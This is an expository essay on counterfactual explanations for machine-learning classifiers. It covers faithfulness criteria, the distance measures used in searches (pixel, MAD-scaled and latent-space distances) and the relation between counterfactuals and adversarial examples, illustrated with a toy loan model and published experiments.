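### Realistic, stable and aligned

Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, define faithfulness for images by three conditions:

1. The counterfactual is a realistic image, so it lies on the data manifold.
2. Realistic images within a small radius of it also receive the new class.
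3. The change from the original points along the normal of the nearby decision boundary, which is the direction at right angles to it.

The third condition concerns the change itself, which Altmeyer and colleagues' definition leaves out. The change *x* − *x*′ must be nearly parallel to *w*, the normal to the decision boundary, so that |cos(*x* − *x*′, *w*)| ≈ 1. For the loan model, the normal points along (1, 2), and the applicant reaches the boundary in that direction with £2,000 more income and £4,000 more savings. This explanation changes both features in proportion to the model's weights. Changing only savings gives a cosine of 0.89, and changing only income gives 0.45.

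The nearest counterfactual never meets the second condition, however small the radius, because it lies on the boundary, where about half the surrounding points are refusals. If every applicant within £1,000 of the counterfactual must also be approved, the change has to increase to about £2,400 of income and £4,900 of savings.

Alignment also depends on the units. If savings are measured in units of £5,000 and income stays in units of £10,000, the same rule becomes income plus savings, and the normal points along (1, 1). The aligned change is now £5,000 of income and £2,500 of savings. Right angles are defined only relative to a way of comparing a pound of income with a pound of savings, and choosing that comparison means choosing a distance. Since Altmeyer and colleagues' measure also needs a distance, neither definition provides a neutral way to choose between distances.

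Alignment can also make an explanation harder to read. When a classifier uses several correlated attributes, a change along the normal alters them all together. Bender and colleagues give the example of a hair-colour classifier for which one such change alters hair colour, gender and make-up. They also want an explainer to supply several counterfactuals that each isolate one direction the decision depends on, and their method changes one direction at a time. But a counterfactual that isolates income in the loan model is poorly aligned with the normal, so isolating a single direction can conflict with alignment.

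The stability condition addresses a concern raised in *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* (2025), that a search can exploit local quirks in a classifier that do not represent its wider behavior, even among realistic images. *Faithful, Sufficient and Understandable* (2026) extends the condition to graphs, data made of nodes and links. Nobody can check the conditions directly for images, because nobody has an exact description of the data manifold. Bender and colleagues rely on indirect scores, such as how often a change also fools a separately trained copy of the classifier. They call these scores necessary but not sufficient, since an adversarial pattern that fools every classifier trained on the same data would pass.

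### Testing the definitions on absurd models

The main disagreement is over whether a faithful explanation must also be plausible. Altmeyer and colleagues define faithfulness separately from plausibility, and *Counterfactual Training* (2026) keeps them separate when it restates both definitions as probabilities. Bender and colleagues require a faithful explanation to be realistic. The difference matters when a model relies on something absurd, because a faithful explanation of that model should look absurd too.

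Bender and colleagues examined a classifier trained to tell freight cars from passenger cars, and found that it labelled a view of empty railway track "freight car". Suppose an explanation turns a photograph of a passenger car into one of empty track. By Altmeyer and colleagues' standard it is implausible, because real pictures of freight cars contain freight cars, but it may well be faithful. It can also meet Bender and colleagues' first condition, which requires the image to be realistic but doesn't require it to show a realistic freight car. Their realism condition is therefore weaker than plausibility, and need not exclude an explanation that reveals this shortcut.

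The definitions give different results for a classifier that responds to a faint speckle that no camera produces. A speckled photograph could be typical of what this classifier has learned, but it fails the first condition because it is unrealistic. Defenders of that condition can reasonably say that the classifier does not rely on the speckle in normal use, because the speckle never appears there. That claim is about the model together with the images it normally receives. It does not help someone who wants to know what function the classifier computes, or whether an attacker could exploit it.

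Requiring stability can exclude a counterfactual that reveals an absurd rule, even when every input is realistic. Suppose the loan model adds 5 to the score of anyone whose savings, in pennies, end in 7. An applicant with exactly £10,000 would be approved with another 7p. This counterfactual is realistic and reveals the rule, but savings of £10,000.06 and £10,000.08 still lead to refusal, so it fails the second condition for any radius above a penny. Altmeyer and colleagues' definition does better here. The extra 5 points multiply an input's probability by about 148, so about 94% of the approved applicants it treats as typical have savings ending in 7. However, a few pennies would barely change their distance-based measure.

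For diagnosis, it is better to report realism and stability separately than to include them in the definition of faithfulness. An unstable counterfactual may reflect a meaningless quirk or the rule an auditor is looking for, and a definition that excludes both can't be used to tell them apart.

### Whether single cases explain anything

Some philosophers object that no choice of distance can make a counterfactual explanatory, because an explanation needs a generalisation and a counterfactual is only a single case. In White and Garcez's example, a bank refuses Mr Jones a loan on an income of $32,000 but would have approved it on $35,000. His income might have no effect on the model until it reaches exactly $35,000, or $34,000 might be enough if he also enrolled on an MBA. The counterfactual leaves both possibilities open, and it does not show how much income matters compared with other features.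 White and Garcez add that no physicist would accept a list of such cases in place of the governing equation.

Buijsman argues that counterfactuals seem to explain only when they suggest a generalisation. If a baseball breaks a window, it helps to hear that a slower ball would not have, because we infer that glass breaks above a certain speed. The window would also have survived if the Earth had been heavy enough, since the ball would have dropped before reaching it, but this explains almost nothing to someone who does not know the physics. Requiring closeness would exclude the heavier Earth, but not every unhelpful counterfactual. For example, one image classifier labelled a photograph of a dragonfly on a yellow shovel "banana", but labelled it correctly when the shovel was red or blue.

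Buijsman also cites user studies. In a 2021 study by van der Waa and colleagues, people who saw two counterfactual cases for each decision did no better than people with no explanation at identifying the factors involved or predicting the system's behaviour. A rule helped people identify the factors but not predict the behaviour. Another study found that people generalise from explanations of single decisions, usually incorrectly.

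Part of the objection is overstated. White and Garcez take their standard from the philosopher James Woodward, as does Buijsman, who notes that its minimum is low. The generalisation Woodward requires can contain errors and has to cover only one case with a different outcome. The applicant's refusal at (1, 1) and approval at (2, 1) already support a crude generalisation, that more income turns a refusal into an approval. So a single case can suggest a shallow explanation, and the dispute is about how to get a deeper one.

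Generalisations about complex models are usually approximate. White and Garcez use a method that fits an equation to a model's outputs near one input. In their example, a neural network gives a person a 26% chance of earning more than $50,000 a year. If the person were married, the equation predicts that the chance would be 61%, but the network's actual output is 57%. The single case is exact, so it shows the equation's error. They accept that such cases help to illustrate what a model has learned.

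Baron proposes giving people two lists, one of every feature or group of features that caused the output and one of close counterfactuals chosen as practical advice. This would remove the risk of omissions, but Baron leaves open whether anyone could compute the first list. Even twenty features form more than a million groups, each with many possible values.

Given this objection, counterfactuals are useful only as evidence from which people generalise, so it matters which terms a distance uses to measure change. Buijsman borrows Woodward's example of a pigeon trained to peck at anything red. "It pecked because the object was scarlet" is true, but "because it was red" is better because it covers more cases correctly. Similarly, "the image is mostly yellow" is probably a better account of the banana error than a list of yellow pixels. But a broader explanation can also be worse, as "because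 it was stimulating" would be if "stimulating" also covered food and a tickle on the chin.

### Criteria for judging a distance

The four criteria below apply to the counterfactuals that a distance measure selects. They concern what the model relies on and don't require the counterfactuals to look sensible.

1. **No idle changes.** Each part of the reported change should contribute to the new output. Reversing the change in shoe size and rerunning the loan model would show that it contributed nothing.
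2. **No hidden reliance.** If the model relies on a feature, some of the reported counterfactuals should change it, even if the reliance is absurd. Researchers can check this with features they have planted.
3. **Correct generalisation.** The conclusion that a reader would naturally draw should predict the model's output for other inputs. This comes in degrees, and *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* proposes giving an explanation credit in proportion to the number of such predictions it gets right.
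4. **Dependence on the model.** Two models that rely on different features should receive different explanations. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues applied an extreme version of this test by randomising a model's weights. A method that gives the same explanation afterwards has explained nothing about the model.

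## Distance in pixels and raw features

The simplest distances compare an altered input with the original one number at a time, using the same numbers that the model receives. Four are in common use. If $\delta_k$ is the change in feature *k*, they are

$$\|\delta\|_0 = \text{number of } \delta_k \neq 0 \qquad \|\delta\|_1 = \sum_k |\delta_k| \qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\sum_k \delta_k^2} \qquad \|\delta\|_\infty = \max_k |\delta_k|$$

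L0 counts the features that change, so for yes-or-no features it is the Hamming distance. L1 adds up the sizes of the changes, L2 is the straight-line distance, and L∞ is the largest change in any one feature. Researchers who attack image classifiers often use L∞ because it limits how much any single pixel can change.

The loan applicant at (1, 1) needs one more point, so the changes *a* in income and *b* in savings must satisfy *a* + 2*b* = 1. Each distance gives a different closest solution.

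| Distance | Nearest counterfactual | What it reveals about the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | income alone by £10,000 or more, or savings alone by £5,000 or more | either feature is enough by itself |
| L1 | savings +£5,000 | savings has the larger weight |
| L2 | income +£2,000, savings +£4,000 | savings has twice the weight of income |
| L∞ | income +£3,333, savings +£3,333 | both weights are positive |

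Under L1, the smallest change goes entirely into savings, because a unit of change adds two points there and only one in income. The smallest L2 change is at right angles to the decision boundary, the direction that Bender and colleagues' alignment condition favours. For any linear model with weights *w* and a shortfall of *m* points, it is $m\,w/\|w\|_2^2$, here (0.2, 0.4). This change shows the whole rule up to a scale factor, which seems a strong reason to prefer L2, but like alignment, it depends on the units.

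### Units and populations

Suppose the lender starts recording savings in thousands of pounds but keeps income in units of £10,000. The rule becomes income + 0.2 × savings, and every applicant gets the same decision as before. The L2 change is still proportional to the weights, which are now 1 and 0.2, so it is about 0.96 units of income and 0.19 units of savings, or £9,615 and £192. The L1 change is now £10,000 more income and no extra savings. An applicant who would have blamed the refusal on low savings will now blame it on low income, although the model is the same.

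The law-school network shows the same effect on real data. Wachter and colleagues coded race as 0 for white and 1 for black, and at first let the search treat it like any other number. For a white student with a grade average of 3.7 and an exam score of 48, the search with plain L2 distance returned a counterfactual with a grade average of 3.5, an exam score of 47.9 and a race of 0.9. Changing race added little to the distance because one unit covers the whole difference between the two groups but only a small part of the range of exam scores.

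A race of 0.9 is meaningless, and Wachter and colleagues later allowed only 0 or 1. But the counterfactuals with fractional values changed race for all five students in their sample. With race restricted to 0 or 1 and the distance they preferred, the counterfactuals left race unchanged for the three white students. The fractional counterfactuals were more informative for someone diagnosing the network.

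The distance they preferred is L1 with each change divided by the feature's median absolute deviation (MAD):

$$d(x, x') = \sum_k \frac{|x_k - x'_k|}{\text{MAD}_k} \qquad \text{MAD}_k = \underset{j}{\text{median}}\,\big|X_{jk} - \underset{l}{\text{median}}\,X_{lk}\big|$$

Here $X_{jk}$ is the value of feature *k* for person *j*. If five applicants have savings of £2,000, £6,000, £10,000, £14,000 and £30,000, the median is £10,000. The distances from it are £8,000, £4,000, £0, £4,000 and £20,000, and their median is £4,000. This last figure would be the same if the richest applicant had £3 million, which is why Wachter and colleagues chose it over the more common standard deviation.

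Units no longer matter, because recording savings in thousands scales the change and the MAD by the same factor. But the explanation now depends on who else applied. Suppose income has a MAD of £10,000. With the five applicants above, an extra £10,000 of income counts as 1 and an extra £5,000 of savings counts as 1.25, so our applicant is told about income. At another lender with the same model, where savings have a MAD of £8,000, the £5,000 counts as 0.625 and the applicant is told about savings. Barocas and colleagues call this kind of scaling "somewhat arbitrary" and give a similar example of two lenders, one whose data equate a year in a job with $5,000 of income and another whose data equate it with $10,000.

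This distance is arbitrary for a person who has to act on the advice, since the spread of other people's savings is a poor guide to how hard it is to save. It is easier to justify for diagnosing a model. With a linear model, the nearest counterfactual under this distance changes only the feature with the largest product of weight and MAD. That feature's typical variation among applicants moves the score most, so it is reasonable to say that the model mainly relies on it for these applicants.

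The formula also fails when more than half of the people share a value for a feature, because the MAD is then zero and the distance is undefined. This happens with every yes-or-no feature that doesn't split the population exactly in half, so race and sex usually need a separate rule. Whoever writes that rule decides how readily race and sex appear in explanations.

Wachter and colleagues had another reason for using L1. An applicant may want to check the lender's file for mistakes. Suppose mistakes in different entries are independent and follow a Laplace distribution, in which the probability of an error falls exponentially with its size. Then the nearest counterfactual under L1 is the most probable set of mistakes that would have changed the decision. This justifies a raw distance for finding errors in the data, but how much a model relies on a feature doesn't depend on how often that feature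 is recorded incorrectly.

### The same search as an attack

In a photograph the raw features are pixel brightnesses, and the nearest counterfactual usually looks identical to the original, partly because there are so many pixels. The L∞ counterfactual for the loan model changes each of two features by a third of a unit. A linear model with 10,000 features of weight 1 and the same shortfall of one point needs a change of only 0.0001 in each. Ian Goodfellow and colleagues attributed adversarial examples to the combined effect of many such small changes in networks that behave almost linearly, though later work disputed that this is the whole cause.

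The methods for finding such images are the methods for finding explanations. DeepFool, an attack from 2016, repeats the step

$$\delta = -\frac{f(x)}{\|\nabla f(x)\|_2^2}\,\nabla f(x)$$

until the class changes. Here *f* is the score measured from the decision boundary and ∇*f* is its gradient. For the loan applicant *f* = 3 − 4 = −1 and the gradient is (1, 2), so a single step gives (0.2, 0.4). The attack has produced the L2 explanation.

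Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, worked out how close the two are in general. For a linear model, the search of Wachter and colleagues with a fixed weight λ on the squared L2 distance gives

$$\delta = \frac{m\,w}{\lambda + \|w\|_2^2}$$

which is (1, 2)/(5 + λ) for the loan applicant. As λ shrinks towards zero, this becomes the DeepFool step. At any fixed λ, the difference between the two is proportional to *m*, so it is smallest for applicants who only just missed. Pawelczyk and colleagues proved upper bounds on the difference for models that are roughly linear near the input, both for DeepFool and for an attack by Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner.

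They then compared how explanation methods and attacks ranked features by how much they changed them, using data about income and about defendants seeking bail. The average rank correlation was between 0.90 and 1.00 when both methods measured distance in raw features, or both in a generator's latent space. It was 0.63 between DeepFool, which measures distance in raw features, and a latent-space explanation method, on a neural network that predicted income. The choice of distance therefore predicted the ranking better than whether a method was designed to explain a model or to fool it.

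### Attempts to separate explanations from attacks

Wachter and colleagues conceded that an adversarial change is "a counterfactual by a different name", and gave two reasons for not worrying. Researchers who built attacks had used inappropriate distances, which spread tiny changes over many pixels instead of changing a few. And the altered images seemed to lie slightly outside the space of real images, so they were not "possible worlds", and a counterfactual needs to come from a possible world as much as it needs to be close. (The worry is not confined to images: Williams and colleagues show that plain L2 can place counterfactuals for a simple linear model where data almost never occur.)

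Browne and Swift reject both reasons. Su and colleagues found that for most images, changing one pixel is enough to make a network choose at least one wrong class. That change is visible and as sparse as possible, but it doesn't help anyone understand the decision. Nor are adversarial images confined to impossible worlds, since they still fool networks when printed and photographed with a cheap camera. Browne and Swift think the real difference is whether the input's dimensions mean something to people, as income does to an applicant and the brightness of one pixel does not.

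The one-pixel result shows that sparsity is not enough. The printed images show only that adversarial images can exist in the world, and Wachter and colleagues could reply that such images hardly ever arise unless somebody makes them.

Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, objects to the appeal to meaning because people also attack models whose features are meaningful. An applicant might get a loan by claiming two more pets than they own. Freiesleben instead distinguishes adversarial examples from counterfactuals by the true label, since only adversarial examples must be misclassified. A perfect classifier of handwritten digits would therefore have counterfactuals but no adversarial examples. For instance, the nearest counterfactual for a 3 might be a 9 that resembles it, which the classifier would correctly label a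 9.

The criterion also explains why searches over pixels tend to find errors. Realistic images fill a tiny part of the space of possible images, and realistic images of different classes lie far apart. If the network assigns a different class to an image near the original, that image is therefore probably unlike anything in the training data, and the network's answers are unreliable for such images.

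Freiesleben notes another, smaller difference between attacks and explanations. An attacker can use any altered input that is close enough, but an explanation needs the closest one. Otherwise it may include a change that had no effect on the model's output, such as a switch from female to male.

If Freiesleben is right, nobody can tell from the model alone whether the L2 counterfactual for the loan applicant is adversarial. The model approves the counterfactual applicant, who has an income of £12,000 and savings of £14,000. Whether that approval is a mistake depends on whether such a person would repay, but the model uses income and savings in the same way whether or not they would.

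### From "adversarial" to "unfaithful"

Pixel counterfactuals can seem unfaithful because the nearest one is almost always adversarial. The argument is that an adversarial change leaves intact everything that indicates the true class, and an accurate classifier must rely on what indicates that class, so the change cannot involve anything the classifier relies on.

The claim that the nearest counterfactual is adversarial holds for networks with ordinary training. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, trained a network that correctly labelled 94.1% of the test images in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. An attack that changed each pixel by at most 3 of 255 brightness levels reduced this to 3.7%. But after adversarial training, in which the network learns from attacked images with their correct labels, accuracy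 under the same attack was 83.2%. So how often the nearest change is adversarial depends on the model as well as on the distance.

The weakest step is the claim that an adversarial change leaves all evidence about the true class intact. It leaves intact the evidence that people can see, but a photograph may also contain evidence invisible to them.

### Patterns that only the model can see

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that it does. They define a feature as any function *f* from images to numbers, with an average of zero. If the label *y* is +1 or −1, the feature is useful when

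$$\mathbb{E}[\,y \cdot f(x)\,] \ge \rho \quad \text{for some } \rho > 0$$

and it is robust when it stays useful after the worst allowed change to each image:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta \in \Delta} y \cdot f(x + \delta)\Big] \ge \gamma \quad \text{for some } \gamma > 0$$

A non-robust feature is one that is useful on ordinary images but points to the wrong class, on average, after such changes.

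To find out whether such features exist, they ran this experiment:

1. Train a network on CIFAR-10 in the ordinary way.
2. For each training image, choose a class at random and change the image invisibly until the network assigns it to that class.
3. Relabel the image with the new class. A photograph that still looks like a dog might now have the label "cat".
4. Train a fresh network on the relabelled images only.
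5. Test it on ordinary photographs with their correct labels.

To a person, the new training set looks like photographs with random labels, and a network that learned from the visible content would score about 10%. The fresh network scored 63.3%, so the invisible patterns that the original network classified as "cat" must also occur in ordinary photographs of cats.

Faint visible traces of "cat" could have leaked into the altered images. Ilyas and colleagues also ran a version in which the new label was a fixed function of the old one, so that every dog, for instance, was labelled "cat". A network that relied on anything visible in that set would learn the wrong answer, yet the newly trained network still reached 43.7% accuracy on ordinary photographs. Crawford and colleagues repeated both versions and got 62.0% on the first and 33.4% on the second.

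An invisible change can therefore remove real evidence for one class and add real evidence for another, so the argument for unfaithfulness fails. Ilyas and colleagues went further, concluding that as long as models rely on such invisible evidence, no explanation of those models can be both meaningful to people and faithful.

### A mismatch between two distances

Ilyas and colleagues also explained mathematically why searching by L2 distance finds these features. They studied two classes with normally distributed data. The best classifier in effect measures distance relative to how much the data vary in each direction, while an attacker uses L2 distance. They proved that the mismatch between these two measures causes the vulnerability.

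An invented example with two features shows what this does to an explanation. A prominent feature averages +1 in cats and −1 in dogs, with a standard deviation of 1. A faint one averages +0.01 in cats and −0.01 in dogs, with a standard deviation of 0.01. The two are equally good evidence. The best classifier computes

$$2 \times \text{prominent} + 200 \times \text{faint}$$

and answers "cat" if the total is positive. For a typical cat at (1, 0.01), each feature contributes 2 to a total of 4.

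The nearest "dog" under L2 differs by 0.0002 in the prominent feature and 0.02 in the faint one. This counterfactual correctly shows that the classifier relies on the faint feature. The classifier relies equally on the prominent feature, but that feature changes so little that a viewer could wrongly conclude that the classifier ignores everything visible.

If the search divided each change by the feature's standard deviation, both features would change equally, so the idea behind the MAD would work here. It works much less well on photographs, where the faint pattern is spread over thousands of pixels that each vary a good deal for other reasons. Rescaling the pixels one at a time therefore does not compensate for the faintness of the whole pattern.

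### Real features, shortcuts and bugs

Researchers have since disagreed about what these patterns are. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) argues that a useful feature should also help with other kinds of training. Li and colleagues made versions of Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs, that contained only non-robust features. A network trained on them with labels kept 64.5% of the accuracy it reached with the ordinary photographs, while two methods that learn from images without labels kept 7.4% and 14.1%. Li and colleagues call the features shortcuts tied to one way of training. This is evidence against the idea that the patterns capture what is in a photograph, but a counterfactual that reports them can still be faithful, because the model being explained is usually a classifier trained with labels, which is the kind that uses them.

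Patterns invisible to people matter in medicine as well. Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images*, repeated the relabelling experiment on five collections of medical images. Networks that had learned only from these patterns reached 59.24% accuracy on tissue slides, where guessing gives 11%, and 81.62% on images for diagnosing pneumonia, where guessing gives 50%. Adversarial training, which discourages reliance on such patterns, lowered accuracy on the tissue slides from 88.55% to 76.08%, but raised it from 24.89% to 45.78% on slides with added noise, blur and similar corruption. A hospital choosing between the two networks would want to know that the ordinary one relies on these patterns, even though no pathologist can see them.

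Gorton and Lewis (2025) offer a rival account in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*. A network can represent more features than it has neurons by letting their representations overlap, which researchers call superposition. Normally few features are active at once, so they interfere little with each other. But an attacker can slightly activate many features that overlap with a target feature, and the interference adds up until the network responds as if the target were present. On this account, an invisible change that produces the answer "dog" might consist largely of features unrelated to dogs.

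Gorton and Lewis tested this on toy networks that represented 100 features with 20 neurons. More superposition generally made the networks easier to attack, and adversarial training reduced superposition. In a real image classifier, they could vary only the robustness and had to estimate superposition indirectly. Their results therefore strongly support superposition as one cause of vulnerability to attack, but don't establish it as the main cause. They also accept the relabelling result, which they explain by supposing that the interfering features are useful.

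Crawford and colleagues provide the most direct evidence about nearest counterfactuals. They distinguish changes that use patterns in the data from "adversarial bugs", which are flaws specific to one trained network. To tell the two apart, they trained four more copies of the network from different random starting points and ran each altered image through them. If the copies' outputs also changed, the alteration had probably used a pattern that any such network would learn, and if their outputs barely changed, it was a bug.

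They counted an alteration as a bug if it changed the copies' average output by less than a tenth of the usual difference between images of the two classes. This is the loosest of their three cut-offs.

| Largest change allowed per pixel (of 255 levels) | Successful attacks that were bugs |
|---|---|
| 1 | 64.3% |
| 3 | 39.6% |
| 5 | 14.5% |
| 8 | 0.2% |

A counterfactual search looks for the smallest change that works, and the smallest changes were the most likely to be bugs. The exact share of bugs is uncertain, since under the strictest cut-off it is only 23.1% at one level, but under every cut-off it falls as the changes get larger. Scoring explanations higher for tiny changes therefore tends to favor bugs.

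A bug is still a true fact about the network, and it's specific to that network in a way that few explanations are, but it lacks generality. Crawford and colleagues made a set of deliberately bug-like images and applied small random flips, crops, rotations and colour shifts. About 86% of them went back to their original class, while about 95% of ordinary adversarial images kept their new class after the same treatment.

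### Reading a pixel difference

An advantage of pixel counterfactuals is that the search uses no second model that could add its own content, so everything in the change comes from the explained model and the choice of distance.

But the viewer sees only a faint speckle, and similar speckles can have very different causes. It could reflect a pattern that helps the network with thousands of ordinary photographs, interference between unrelated features, or a blind spot that would vanish if the photograph were cropped. Even a speckle that looks meaningless may be related to something meaningful. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) describes small patterns that look like noise on their own but are entangled with the patterns behind recognisable features.

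Distinguishing these cases requires further experiments, such as showing the altered image to retrained copies of the network or training a new network on the change. These experiments can show that the network relies on something in the speckle, but they don't let us describe it in words or show how much the network also relies on ears and tails.

Adversarial training makes the changes larger and easier to recognise, but it produces a different network, whose explanations do not explain the one already in use. Another remedy is to keep the network and restrict the search to realistic images. Ilyas and colleagues warn against this kind of remedy because forcing an explanation to look sensible hides predictive features that a standard model uses but people cannot see.

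## Distance in a generator's latent space

Restricting a search to realistic inputs requires a description of which inputs are realistic. Nobody can write one down for photographs, so researchers train a second model, the generator, on real data and search only the inputs it can produce. They then measure distance in the generator's coordinates instead of in the input's original units, such as pixel values or pounds.

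### How a generator confines the search

The simplest suitable generator is an autoencoder, which consists of two neural networks: an encoder *e* that compresses an input *x* into a short list of numbers *z*, and a decoder *g* that turns the list back into an input. The latent space is the space of all such lists. Training adjusts both networks to make *g*(*e*(*x*)) as close to *x* as possible. A short list cannot record every arrangement of pixels, so the decoder learns to produce arrangements like those in its training images.

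Dombrowski, Gerken and colleagues (2022), in *Diffeomorphic Counterfactuals with Generative Models*, describe the search in a simple form:

1. Encode the original input as *z*.
2. Decode *z*, run the explained model on the result, and calculate how its score for the target class responds to a small change in each entry of *z*.
3. Move *z* a small step in the direction that raises the score fastest.
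4. Repeat until the model gives the target class with the required confidence, then return the decoded input.

Both networks stay fixed throughout. The search differs from one over pixels only in that it adjusts *z*.

Other generators, such as normalising flows, can replace the autoencoder. A flow is a network that can be inverted exactly, so every input has its own *z*, with as many entries as the input. Training places realistic inputs near the centre of the latent space and strange ones far out. Unlike autoencoders, flows lose no information, but they scale less well because they need a great deal of memory for large images.

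Many recent methods for photographs use a diffusion model, which learns to remove noise from images in many small steps. ACE, a method from 2023, adds noise to the current image, uses the diffusion model to remove it, and traces the classifier's response back through the denoising steps. This suppresses much of the change that would make the image unrealistic. The diffusion model therefore constrains the search, but ACE still measures closeness in pixels. It penalises the size of the pixel change and finishes by restoring the original pixels in some regions.

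### What counts as near

Pawelczyk, Broelemann and Kasneci (2020), in *Learning Model-Agnostic Counterfactual Explanations for Tabular Data*, define the latent distance between two inputs as the distance between their codes:

$$d_L(x, x') = \|e(x) - e(x')\|_p$$

Measuring distance in a generator's latent space avoids having to set distances by hand, which is difficult for features like occupation because there is no obvious number for the distance between two occupations. Under this definition, two applicants are close if the encoder gives them similar codes. The encoder learns to assign these codes from patterns in the data.

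Ranking changes to an image by latent distance can almost reverse their ranking by pixel distance. Dombrowski and colleagues point out that rotating a handwritten digit slightly may change many pixels a lot, although it should count as a tiny change. A faint speckle changes every pixel very little but moves the image away from the data. On photographs of celebrities, they found that pixel distance did not distinguish adversarial examples from counterfactuals made with a flow, but the adversarial examples were further from the originals in the flow's latent space.

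They also proved why this happens. If *J* is the matrix that describes how the decoded input responds to each entry of *z*, a small latent step of size λ changes the input by approximately

$$\Delta x = \lambda\, J J^{\top} \nabla f$$

where a search over raw features would use λ∇*f*. The extra factor *JJ*ᵀ stretches the step in directions where real data vary and shrinks it elsewhere. For a well-trained flow, the part of the step that leads off the data manifold shrinks to nothing as the manifold becomes thinner. Autoencoders have the same property if they can reproduce all the real data.

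Pawelczyk, Broelemann and Kasneci call the resulting counterfactuals "faithful", meaning close to real data and connected to it. Altmeyer and colleagues would call this plausibility.

### The loan model on a line

Suppose that every applicant's savings follow from their income by the rule

$$\text{savings} = 0.5 + 0.5 \times \text{income}$$

in units of £10,000. The applicant at (1, 1) fits this rule. A perfect autoencoder needs only one latent coordinate, which can be income itself, so *g*(*z*) = (*z*, 0.5 + 0.5*z*). The loan model's score for a decoded applicant is then *z* + 2(0.5 + 0.5*z*) = 2*z* + 1. It is 3 at *z* = 1 and reaches 4 at *z* = 1.5. The search returns (1.5, 1.25), which means £5,000 more income and £2,500 more savings.

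The counterfactual is valid and describes a believable applicant. But the line alone determines that income changes twice as much as savings, while the model gives savings twice the weight of income. Anyone who assumed that the feature with the larger change was more important would wrongly conclude that the model gives income more weight.

If the loan model instead ignored savings and approved any income of at least £15,000, the search would return the same applicant, (1.5, 1.25). The two models rely on different features but receive the same explanation, even though the change in savings does not affect the second model's decision. In this example, the explained model determines how far the search moves along the line, and the data determine the line's direction.

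A user who sees only the output of the latent search cannot tell the two models apart, but resetting one feature at a time would distinguish them. If savings are reset to £10,000, the income-only model still approves the applicant, while the loan model's score drops to 3.5 and it refuses.

### Directions that the generator leaves out

A third lender rewards people who save more than is usual for their income. Its model computes

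$$\text{score} = \text{savings} - 0.5 \times \text{income}$$

and approves at 0.6 or more. Everywhere on the line the score is 0.5, so no value of *z* changes the decision and the search finds nothing. Yet another £1,000 of savings, with the same income, would get this applicant approved.

Real savings would scatter around the line, and a flow can represent the scatter with a second coordinate. Suppose incomes have a standard deviation of £10,000 and savings deviate from the line with a standard deviation of σ. A latent step for the third lender then changes the input by λ(0, σ²), which affects only savings. If σ is £1,000, the £1,000 change the applicant needs is one unit away in latent space, and the flow search can find it. If σ is £100, the same change is ten units away, far beyond any applicant the flow would normally generate. A search that stays among realistic applicants will miss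 it, because the shrinking that keeps speckle out of photographs also shrinks the changes this lender's rule depends on.

Something similar can happen when image features occur together. *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers* (2022) describes a generator trained on photographs in which horses often appear with a tag naming the image's source. When it fills in part of a picture that contains a horse, it adds the tag. If a classifier relied only on the tag, a counterfactual from this generator might remove both the horse and the tag, and a viewer would probably conclude that the classifier recognises horses. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) points out more generally that it can be hard to tell whether a generated image reflects the classifier's boundary, the patterns the generator learned or a quirk of the search.

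The generator doesn't have to be trained on the same data as the classifier, though. *Beyond Trivial Counterfactual Explanations with Diverse Valuable Explanations* (2021) tested a latent-space method, DiVE, on a smile classifier trained on data with a planted link between smiling and gender. DiVE's generator had not been trained on that data, but its counterfactuals for the biased classifier still changed gender along with the smile, and they exposed the bias better than the rival method's did. So latent search can reveal a shortcut when the generator can vary the feature the shortcut relies on.

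Changing the training data does not remove all correlations, because the new data have their own. Alipour, Lahiri and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Image Classifiers Using Contrastive Counterfactuals in Generative Latent Spaces*, used generators trained by others and found that altering one facial attribute also altered others. They regard this as a merit because it reflects how attributes occur together in real faces. Anyone diagnosing a classifier needs to test each extra change separately, because the classifier may not respond to it.

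### A distance taken straight from the data

Williams and colleagues get a similar effect without a generator. They treat the original input and the counterfactual as two related draws from one normal distribution with mean μ and covariance Σ, which records how much each feature varies and which features vary together. Their search minimises

$$(x' - c)^{\top} \Sigma^{-1} (x' - c) \qquad \text{where} \quad c = \alpha x + (1 - \alpha)\mu$$

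plus a penalty for missing the desired output. This is the squared Mahalanobis distance from *c*, and it makes changes cheap when they follow the usual pattern of the data and expensive when they break it. With α = 1 it would equal the squared latent distance for the two-coordinate flow above. So an explicit formula can bring in the data's correlations just as a neural network does.

A smaller α moves the centre *c* from the applicant towards the average applicant. Suppose the average applicant has an income of £30,000 and savings of £20,000. With α = 0.9 the centre is (1.2, 1.1), which the loan model refuses with a score of 3.4, so the model still influences where the search ends. With α = 0.3, a value Williams and colleagues used for some images, the centre is (2.4, 1.7), which the model approves with a score of 5.8. If the search only has to reach approval, it can stop at the centre, and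 it would then give the same explanation for every model that approves an applicant at (2.4, 1.7).

To test the distance, Williams and colleagues substituted it into existing methods and generated 3,000 counterfactuals for each method on each of four datasets. For each one, they counted how many of its five nearest real neighbours had the desired class. They also counted how many features they could reset to their original values without losing the new output, which directly measures idle changes.

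When the search of Wachter and colleagues used the new distance on census data, the share of neighbours with the desired class rose from 5.8% to 11.5%, and idle changes fell from 4.9 to 3.9 per counterfactual. On home-equity loans, the share of neighbours also rose, but idle changes increased from 1.8 to 6.9. Williams and colleagues found that the home-equity data varied far more in some directions than in others, and that the direction of greatest variation carried little information for the classifier. The search therefore had to combine many small changes in other directions, some of which had no effect.

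The same benchmark included the autoencoder method of Pawelczyk, Broelemann and Kasneci. On the census data, its counterfactuals scored perfectly on realism, since all their neighbours had the desired class, but they changed an average of 9.1 features unnecessarily. On data about rice grains, the method made slightly fewer unnecessary changes than the search of Wachter and colleagues, 2.3 against 2.5. Realistic counterfactuals therefore need not contain many unnecessary changes, although those for the census data did.

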